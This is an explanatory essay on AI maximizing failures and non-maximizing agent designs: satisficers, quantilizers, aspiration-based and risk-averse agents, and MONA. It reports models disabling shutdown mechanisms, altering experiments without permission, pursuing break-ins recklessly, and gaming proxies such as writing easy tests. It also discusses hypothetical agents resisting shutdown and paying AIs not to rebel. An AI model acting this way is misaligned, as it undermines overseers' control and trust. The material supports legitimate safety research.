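The paperclip maximizer never has enough paperclips, so another test for maximizing is whether a model can stop. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose 2026, first released in September 2025) gave two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, four simple tasks based on ideas from biology and economics. It ran ten trials of 100 steps with each model. At every step the model saw the current numbers, its rewards and all its past actions.

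In one task, a simple form of homeostasis, the model had to keep a level close to a target. At each step it chose how much to consume, which raised the level, and then a random change moved the level up or down. Each unit consumed earned one point. If the level was more than 10 away from the target, the model lost ten points for every unit of distance. Both models mostly did well.

The models did much worse with two such levels, even though the levels didn't affect each other. Typically a model managed both for a while and then began pushing one up. In the most extreme run, GPT-4o mini consumed 15 units of one resource at step 31, then 20, 25, 30 and 35. It kept raising the amount by five, with a few interruptions, until it consumed 325 units at step 99. The run ended with that level 10,978 above its target.

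It is hard to say what the model was maximizing, though its behavior looks like that of a runaway maximizer. It wasn't maximizing reward, because consuming 325 units earned 325 points, while the penalty for being so far above the target was about 110,000. It probably wasn't maximizing consumption either. The task set no upper limit, so the model could have asked for a billion units at step 31, but it added only five.

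Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations. One is self-imitation, in which a model continues the pattern of its past actions instead of following the instructions. It may also default to assuming that more is better, a tendency they associate with reinforcement learning. Another possibility is that developers add up different rewards in training, which can teach a model that a lot of one thing makes up for a lack of another. A long, repetitive task may also gradually change the model's internal state, which they cautiously compare to boredom or fatigue.

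Self-imitation seems to explain these runs best. In another task, the model divided ten units between two totals at each step, and adding to either total earned less as that total grew. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved from an even split to 10 and 0, one unit at a time, and stayed there until the end. By then, giving all ten units to the neglected total would have earned almost seven times as much.

The same habit can also make a model take too little. In a potato-harvesting task, GPT-4o mini settled into taking 2, 3 and 4 potatoes over and over while the field held 20. It could have taken 5 every time and the field would still have grown back to 20. A tendency to maximize doesn't explain this, but repeating a pattern does. Since the models can do these tasks without seeing their past actions, researchers could test this explanation by leaving the history out of the prompt.

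It is unclear how common the runaway behavior is. Pihlakas and Kuriakose report no overall rates. They chose their published examples to illustrate kinds of failure, and some runs succeeded from start to finish. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the same experiments, they write that a model that has gone wrong usually doesn't recover. Both models are well behind current ones. Still, an ordering program that bought five more crates of milk every day than the day before would be a problem for a shop, whatever the cause.

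### Steady aims or accidents

Whether advanced AI will fail like a maximizer with the wrong goal or like a careless worker is the question behind *The Hot Mess of AI*. In it, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split a model's errors into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. One model always answers 104, and another answers 96 half the time and 104 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 16. The first model's error is all bias, because it makes the same error every time. The second model's answers average 100, so its error is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

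The researchers measured this for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on problems including science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each problem. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder problems take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same problem. The longer attempts were still more incoherent, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

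The effect of model size was less clear. In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones. The team also trained small networks to copy the steps of a program that minimizes a mathematical function. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

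Averaging several answers to a question reduces variance, but an agent usually can't do this with irreversible actions, such as deleting a customer's files. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect that when advanced AI fails at long, difficult tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Critics objected first to the word "incoherent". *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that the paper defines the word in a technical way and then draws conclusions that depend on its ordinary meaning. The measure is a share, so it can rise while a model becomes steadier:

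| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 6 | 4 | 10 | 40% |
| Stronger model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 67% |

Replying below the critique, one of the paper's authors agreed that the word had caused confusion. The author said the team had measured only whether a model makes the same errors each time it attempts a task, and that some of their writing had overstated what this implies for superintelligence. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, another author, defended the main argument. He would much rather face a model whose rare failures have nothing in common than one whose failures all serve the same goal. He also trusts measured trends more than thought experiments as a guide to superintelligence, because trends in AI have often continued from small systems to large ones.

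That is a reasonable preference, but the trend has to be in the relevant property. A capable model with a harmful goal would usually have no reason to get a chemistry question wrong, so its goal would not appear in these measurements. A model can also make varied mistakes while pursuing a consistent goal, just as a chess player who loses ten games through ten different blunders may have been trying to win all of them.

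Hägele and colleagues believe the objectives in their tests were well specified, and they make an exception for badly specified ones. They worry that if developers train a model on a badly specified objective, bias will come to dominate as the model improves, because the model will get better at pursuing the wrong thing. Their results therefore do not weaken the argument about proxies, and they conclude that research on reward hacking and badly specified goals has become relatively more important.

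Others doubt that the experiments show much about the models. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results also fit a plausible explanation unrelated to the models tested. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but argues that "incoherence" covers at least three kinds of failure, with different causes and remedies.

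### Whether the results conflict

On long tasks, *BioBlue* describes failures that follow a clear pattern, while *The Hot Mess of AI* describes failures that vary. Both can be true, because a model can fail in a consistent direction within one run and still behave differently from run to run. Suppose a model keeps a level exactly on target in nine runs out of ten and ends the tenth 10,000 above it. The average is 1,000 above target, so the squared bias is 1 million, while the variance is 9 million. By Hägele and colleagues' measure, 90% of the error is incoherent, even though the one bad run went steadily in the wrong direction.

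A low bias is therefore only partly reassuring. It suggests that many copies of a model won't all fail in the same way, which matters if we're worried that they will work together toward a shared goal. But a single copy can still fail someone who depends on it.

The results on preferences are easier to reconcile. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose, while Zhou and Ackerman gave them a chance to work for what they had chosen. A model can give consistent answers because it was trained on human writing or is playing a consistent character, without having any motive to act. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier research in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. So preferences may affect a model's judgments much more than how well it does a task such as translation.

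The age of the models may explain another difference. Everitt and colleagues found models in early 2025 that didn't try hard enough, whereas more recent agents sometimes seem to try too hard. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had pursued their tasks recklessly in several security tests, discounting evidence that the systems they were breaking into were real. Such an agent resembles a maximizer of its assigned task because it gives too little weight to everything else.

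However, recent models don't always put the assigned task first. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found that each of 12 recent models sometimes blocked or altered an experiment without permission in a simulated AI company, though the team had deliberately searched for situations that would lead to this.

A model that interferes with an experiment may be pursuing a goal of its own, or it may be reacting to a situation that looks wrong. Researchers could tell these apart by blocking the model's first way of interfering and seeing whether it looks for another, as the robot taxi does when a bridge closes. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment comes closest to this test among those on preferences that nobody assigned, because it gave models a new way to get what they had said they preferred. They found no sign that the models used it, but they have not yet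 tested the kind of agent that broke into real systems.

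## Designs that aim at enough instead of the most

Because it is hard to tell what a trained model is pursuing, some researchers have tried to design agents that don't fully maximize a value. Most of these designs fix a flaw in a simpler design.

### Ten paperclips and no more

Suppose we cap the paperclip maximizer's goal, so that its utility is 1 if at least ten paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. An eleventh paperclip then adds no utility, so the agent has no use for a galaxy full of factories.

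The agent still maximizes, but now it maximizes its chance of having ten paperclips. Suppose it has made ten and thinks there is a 1% chance that it miscounted. A recount would reduce this to 0.1%, and another to 0.01%. Each recount helps less than the one before but always helps a little, and the agent doesn't care about the resources it uses. It may also buy better cameras, guard the paperclips, and stop anyone who might take one.

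We could subtract utility for the agent's effort. If each recount carries a penalty of 0.001 units of utility, the agent does the first recount, which gains 0.009, but stops before the second, which gains only 0.0009. This works only for the kinds of effort we remember to penalize. If the agent can use other people's computers without a penalty, it has no reason to stop.

The cap does give the agent less reason to fight. Suppose that accepting shutdown would leave it 99% sure of keeping its ten paperclips, and that the engineers would melt them down if it resisted and lost. Resisting would be worthwhile only if it had more than a 99% chance of winning, because winning could make it at most one percentage point surer of keeping them. The cap is therefore useful only against an agent that might lose.

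### Satisficers that become maximizers

An agent that tolerated a small risk of failure wouldn't have to keep recounting. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes a satisficer that accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a threshold. If each paperclip is worth one unit of utility and the threshold is 9, the agent can stop once it is 90% sure that it has made ten.

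Armstrong thought that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximizer. A maximizer gets at least as much expected utility as an agent that sometimes settles for less, so a satisficer that can rewrite its own program can easily reach its threshold by becoming a maximizer. He concluded that, without very well written rules against this, we should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

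A commenter called BruceyB gave an example. Sally is a satisficer with a threshold of 9 who appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10. Sally knows she would accept the 9, because they would satisfy her. Before the toss, her expected number of paperclips is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 8 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 9 = 8.5$$

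which is below her threshold. As a maximizer she would hold out for the 10, which brings the expected number to 9. Becoming a maximizer satisfies her and staying a satisficer doesn't, so she rewrites herself.

Another commenter asked why Sally couldn't just plan to turn down the 9. If she can commit to a whole strategy in advance, she doesn't need to rewrite herself. Armstrong agreed, but took this to mean that a satisficer who chooses strategies would already behave like a maximizer in many situations. The example is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because the highest expected number any strategy can achieve in this game is 9, so only the best possible strategy meets Sally's threshold. With a threshold of 8.5, she could take the 9 and remain a satisficer.

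The argument also depends on what "good enough" means. Armstrong's satisficer works out the average number of paperclips and then compares it with the threshold. One commenter found it more natural to ignore all paperclips beyond the ninth before taking the average. The two methods score Sally's options, and two others, as follows:

| Option | Average first, then cap at 9 | Cap at 9 first, then average |
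|---|---|---|
| 9 paperclips for certain | 9 | 9 |
| One chance in $10^{100}$ of $10^{101}$ paperclips | 9 | Almost 0 |
| Sally stays a satisficer | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Sally becomes a maximizer | 9 | 8.5 |

If Sally caps first, she gains nothing by becoming a maximizer, and she turns down the absurd gamble. But she is then maximizing a capped value, and may recount her paperclips forever. Armstrong replied that satisficers of his kind tend to become maximizers, while those that cap first already are.

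A satisficer's rule also doesn't specify which satisfactory option it will take. One such option may be to build a maximizer as a helper, which might keep working long after the satisficer had reached its threshold. Armstrong considered requiring the agent to keep its expected utility above the threshold in the future as well. The agent could do this by blinding itself or switching itself off, because its expected utility can't fall if it never learns anything new.

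In 2017, Armstrong described agents that generally wouldn't turn themselves into maximizers, because they aim for an expected utility that is neither too low nor too high. For example, if an agent aimed to keep its expected number of paperclips as close as possible to 8.5, becoming a maximizer would make it overshoot that number.

### Choosing at random from the best tenth

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer needs a trusted distribution, a set of actions weighted by how likely someone trustworthy is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. Suppose a careful trader is equally likely to choose any of 10,000 plans, and one of them would crash the market. If that plan earns a dollar more than any other, a maximizer will choose it. A quantilizer with a $q$ of 0.1 picks from the 1,000 most profitable plans, so it has at most one chance in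 1,000 of causing the crash.

The same reasoning gives a general guarantee. A quantilizer never takes an action more than $1/q$ times as often as the trusted distribution does. If $D(a)$ and $Q(a)$ are the probabilities of action $a$ under the trusted distribution and the quantilizer, and $c(a)$ is the harm it does, which is never negative, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q} \sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

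With a $q$ of 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times that of the trusted distribution, even if the designers don't know which actions are harmful. MIRI adds that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit harm this way.

Quantilizing also partly answers Armstrong's objection that building a maximizer is an effective way to satisfice. A quantilizer would build one at most ten times as often as the trader would, which may be almost never. The same limit applies to resisting shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli's counting argument covers quantilizers that draw on all outcomes equally, but drawing on a trusted distribution instead can make resistance rare.

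A tenfold increase in a small risk may still be too much. The trader has a one in 10,000 chance of crashing the market with each choice, and the quantilizer has up to a one in 1,000 chance. Over 1,000 independent choices, the chance of at least one crash is about 10% for the trader and up to about 63% for the quantilizer.

Harm that takes several steps can become much more than ten times as likely. Suppose a crash requires three unusual orders in a row, and the trader places each one 1% of the time. She places all three once in a million times. A quantilizer that chooses each order separately could place each one 10% of the time, and all three once in 1,000 times. If it chose among whole sequences of orders instead, the crash would again be at most ten times as likely as with the trader. But SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig on non-maximizing agents, points out that the number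 of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of situations, so searching through them soon becomes impractical.

Choosing $q$ is also hard. Suppose the 50 most profitable of the 10,000 plans are all harmful. With a $q$ of 0.1, the quantilizer picks a harmful plan 5% of the time, but with a $q$ of 0.001 it always does.

### Where the trusted actions come from

One objection is that a quantilizer is just a maximizer with a limit on how long a description of its plan can be. Suppose we number plans as we draw them at random. The first 4,096 will almost certainly include one from the best thousandth, and 12 bits are enough to give its number. A maximizer that could send only 12 bits would therefore do about as well as a quantilizer with a $q$ of 1/1,000. Many people who worry about superintelligence doubt that limiting its output would make it safe, since a very short message can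 start a very powerful program. If they are right, the same reason for doubt applies to quantilizers.

This objection is strong if the plans come from a process that doesn't favor safe plans. If they come from a careful trader, a dangerous program may be much rarer among them than we would expect from its length. The trader's caution then provides most of the safety, and the quantilizer only limits how much of it is lost.

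In practice, developers would probably train a model to imitate the trader, and the imitation may be less careful than she is. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) studies agents that have to stay close to an imitation of a trusted policy. In a new situation, even an ideal imitator can't be sure what the trusted person would do, so it has to give some probability to actions that person would never take. An agent can therefore take such actions while staying fairly close to the imitation, and adding training data reduces this problem extremely slowly. A quantilizer has the same problem, because its guarantee is only as good as the distribution it draws from.

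*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers on three games with a misleading proxy. The quantilizers learned from recordings of people playing and imitated only the recordings that scored highest on the proxy. Carey compared them with an agent that imitated all the recordings and one that maximized the proxy through reinforcement learning.

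| Game | What the designer wants | Proxy | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Reach the finish quickly | How far right the car is | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | Stay up and move forward | How far the robot leans forward | Leaned over and fell |
| Video Pinball | Score well without a known trick | The score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

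The quantilizers beat the maximizer at what the designer wanted in all three games. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, with a $q$ of 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The comparison with imitation matters more, because there is no reason to quantilize if copying people works better.

Carey also showed that the guarantee depends on the direction of the proxy's errors. If the proxy can overestimate how good an action is but can underestimate it only by a limited amount, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. If there is no limit on how much the proxy can underestimate, quantilizing gives no guarantee, while imitation still does. Of the three games, only Video Pinball met the condition for quantilizing, yet the quantilizers did best in Hopper, so the theory did not predict the results of these small experiments well.

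Developers already do something similar when they keep the highest-scoring of many answers. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, this helps only up to a point, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes ways to find that point and stop there. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested softer selection on robots. The system generated 75 possible actions and picked one at random, favoring those with higher scores. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of their tasks safely. Moderately soft selection raised this by eight or nine percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of that gain.

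### Aiming at a target

People usually want a room at a comfortable temperature, not as warm as possible. For goals like this, the SatisfIA project studies agents that have to bring the expected value of some quantity to a target, which the project calls an aspiration. A satisficer with a minimum target could still maximize, but an aspiration-based agent has to meet its target without exceeding it.

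An agent whose target is an expected value can always hit it in a disastrous way. For example, an agent told to return the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level could toss a weighted coin and cause either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect. With the right weights, the expected temperature would be exactly on target.

SatisfIA's algorithm chooses moderate actions instead. It first calculates the lowest and highest expected totals each action could lead to. At each step, it picks one action aimed at or below the target and another aimed at or above it, then chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the target. It then sets a new target for the next step. If its model of the world is correct and the target lies between the lowest and highest possible expected totals, this method is guaranteed to hit the target on average.

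One of the project's examples is an agent that goes to a market to buy apples, which come in packs of three. It can buy one pack or two. If it walks, it is sure to arrive in time, but if it takes the bus, there is a one in three chance that it will arrive too late and come home with nothing. Suppose its target is an average of 4 apples. It could use either of these plans:

| Plan | No apples | 3 apples | 6 apples | Average |
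|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk, and buy one pack two times out of three | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 4 |
| Take the bus, and buy two packs if it arrives in time | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 4 |

A maximizer would have to walk and buy two packs. An agent with a target usually has many acceptable plans, so its designers can add criteria for choosing the safest one. These criteria are needed because a plan can meet the target on average and still often end badly.

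In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), Dima, Fischer and colleagues extended the method to several quantities at once. For example, the agent's goal might be to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. They also suggest general safety criteria, such as preferring actions that don't leave the agent able to throw its surroundings into disorder. In their algorithm, an agent can change in the opposite direction to Sally: it may start as a satisficer that accepts anything above a minimum and later adopt a range that excludes the maximum.

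Good safety criteria are hard to write. SatisfIA considered an agent that has a week to collect 14 apples and can pick or eat up to six a day. A rule against extreme targets made it pick six on each of the first two days. A rule against extreme daily harvests made it do nothing for four days, so it had to pick six on each of the last two. Both rules covered only the next step, and the project has since proposed others that cover more steps. It also advises against strictly minimizing any such criterion, since the criterion may itself be a faulty proxy.

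The guarantee assumes that the world is finite and never returns to an earlier state, and that the agent can predict it correctly. SatisfIA's approach also has engineers write the decision rule by hand and keep it separate from whatever the agent learns. That rules out building the agent as a single large neural network, the way developers build language models. The agent might still get someone else to maximize for it, a problem that SatisfIA has so far set aside.

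### Diminishing returns

Giving the agent several goals, each with diminishing returns, also discourages extremes. Suppose a city planner's AI has 100 plots of land for homes and parks. If it maximizes the number of homes plus the number of parks, it may use all the land for whichever is slightly easier to build. If it maximizes the sum of the square roots of those two numbers, an even split scores 14.1, while using all the land for homes scores 10.

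An agent that maximizes a function of two goals may still sacrifice one for the other. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a function that increases with both the number of meals a restaurant prepares and its customers' satisfaction, but is highest when the restaurant completely sacrifices satisfaction to prepare more meals. Diminishing returns on each goal make such an outcome less likely, but they protect only the goals included in the function.

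One of Armstrong's commenters hoped that a long enough list would also protect goods that aren't on it, because the things people care about are so closely connected that an agent could hardly provide hundreds of them and ruin the rest. Armstrong replied that an agent with several thresholds is equivalent to one with a single threshold on whichever goal is furthest behind. That is correct, but a long list can still rule out many bad plans, so the reply doesn't refute the commenter.

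Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes designing AI systems to value each additional amount of resources, such as money or computing power, less than the last, whatever their other goals. Such a system would prefer $40 for certain to a 50% chance of $100. If it turned out to have harmful goals, people could pay it not to rebel. Forethought thinks ten cents a day might be enough, whereas an AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount and had a 50% chance of taking over the universe would demand more than half the universe.

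Forethought recommends a type of risk aversion in which utility approaches a limit. For illustration, let the utility of $x$ dollars be

$$U(x) = 1 - e^{-x/100}$$

and suppose that a successful rebellion has a utility of almost 1 and a failed one 0. The payment needed to prevent a rebellion then depends on how far the AI trusts people to pay:

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Payment needed if the AI is sure of getting it | Payment needed if it is 95% sure |
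|---|---|---|
| 50% | $69 | $75 |
| 90% | $230 | $294 |
| 99% | $461 | No amount is enough |

So payment works only while the AI thinks it is more likely to get paid than to win. A commenter worried that this would remove the early warnings, because weak AIs would take the money and the first to rebel would be one that nobody could stop. That is a real drawback, although people might use the extra time to make later systems safer, and Forethought suggests paying AIs to reveal their own harmful goals.

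A risk-averse AI is still a maximizer, and developers would have to train it to be risk-averse. Forethought is cautiously optimistic that they can, partly because choices between sums of money are easy to reward correctly. But an AI could learn to choose the $40 in training without being risk-averse when the stakes are much higher.

### Agents that are unsure of their goal

An agent that knows it might be wrong about its goal has a reason to let people correct it. Suppose a robot could book a holiday that its owner would either love (worth 10) or hate (worth −8). It can book it at once, do nothing, or ask her. If she understands her own wishes, the robot will never book a holiday she would hate if it asks first, but she might give the wrong answer.

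| | Book at once | Do nothing | Ask, if she is never wrong | Ask, if she is wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure she would love it | 2.8 | 0 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 99% sure she would love it | 9.8 | 0 | 9.9 | 7.9 |

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves a general version of this. If the owner never makes mistakes, asking is never worse than acting alone. If she does make mistakes, a robot that is certain what she wants never asks, while the best choice for an uncertain robot depends on the details. The paper concludes that a robot must represent its own uncertainty to remain under supervision, but uncertainty doesn't guarantee this, because a robot that learns enough about its owner may stop asking.

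The paper also explains why an AI should allow for gaps in people's preferences. Developers usually ask people which of two answers is better, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Someone torn between honesty and kindness may choose the honest answer on Monday and the kind one on Tuesday. The AI will then interpret her inconsistency as a mistake, which gives it less reason to defer to her. Letting her report that the answers are incomparable would remove this problem.

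A robot could also have gaps in its preferences. Elliott Thornley has proposed training agents to have no preference between being shut down sooner and being shut down later, much as a person might be unable to choose between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album. Such an agent would have no reason to give anything up to delay its shutdown.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* instead gives obedience to shutdown instructions strict priority over everything else. It cites an experiment in which Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of tasks. A finite bonus for obeying would have to be larger than anything the agent could gain by carrying on, and that amount grows with the number of tasks. An infinite bonus would always be large enough, but the agent would then value good and bad work equally,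 because infinity plus 5 is no more than infinity plus 2. With strict priority, the agent can still compare the quality of its work among the options that obey.

The paper admits that strict priorities can be paralyzing. A robot that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive, because every trip carries some risk of killing someone. The paper argues that an instruction to shut down is much clearer. But the robot it describes always knows whether it has received that instruction. A robot that might miss the instruction could spend all its time checking for messages, like the agent that keeps recounting its ten paperclips.

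*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that is cautious about the world instead of its goal. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards, it avoids new situations where it can't rule out low rewards, and it leaves exploring to human mentors. The paper proves that the agent does nearly as well as its best mentor while needing the mentors less and less often. Its safety depends on the mentors, since it avoids only the irreversible mistakes they would avoid.

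### What the limits cost

Companies are unlikely to use a safer agent that does much worse work. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concluded that satisficers and quantilizers would probably not be worth the loss in performance, because they restrict an agent's planning in every task, including harmless ones.

How much a quantilizer gives up depends on the task. Suppose the profits of the trader's plans follow a normal distribution, and each choice she makes has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster.

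| Rule | Average profit, in standard deviations above the trader's | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the trader | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Quantilizer, $q$ = 0.1 | 1.8 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Quantilizer, $q$ = 0.01 | 2.7 | 1 in 100 |
| Quantilizer, $q$ = 0.001 | 3.4 | 1 in 10 |
| Take the best of 10,000 plans | 3.9 | Almost two in three |

The mildest quantilizer gets almost half the extra profit of the most aggressive rule at a much lower risk. In ordinary trading, that may be a good bargain. But a quantilizer can't do anything the trusted distribution never does, so it would be little help to a mathematician who wanted a proof no human would think of. DeepMind's judgment seems right for the most ambitious uses of AI, but less convincing for jobs people already do well.

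Designers of the other agents reply that their limits reduce usefulness less. The SatisfIA team thinks that aiming for a range instead of an exact target should make no difference in almost all real tasks. For example, someone who wants 14 apples doesn't lose much by getting 13 or 15. Forethought argues that a risk-averse AI could be about as useful as any other if it wants to follow instructions, because it can be cautious with its own resources without being cautious with the user's. If it had harmful goals, it might even be more useful, because payment would give it a reason to work hard.

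DeepMind's *MONA* (2025) limits how far ahead an agent learns to plan. Suppose a coding agent first writes tests and then writes code that has to pass them. If its training rewards both steps for the final result, it may learn to write easy tests. *MONA* rewards each step separately, so that later success never reinforces an earlier step. To give the agent a reason to write good tests, an overseer rates how useful they look. Easy tests look less useful than thorough ones, so the overseer can discourage the trick without noticing it. In experiments with language models, this prevented the agents from learning tricks that take several steps.

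The method can also stop an agent from learning good long-term plans that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. *MONA* adds that an agent with no incentive to use such tricks might still happen on one by luck, though this seems very unlikely for tricks that take careful planning. DeepMind noted in 2025 that the method was the only one of these approaches that had been tested much in advanced systems. Agents now do longer tasks, in which long-term planning is worth more and an overseer has more steps to judge.
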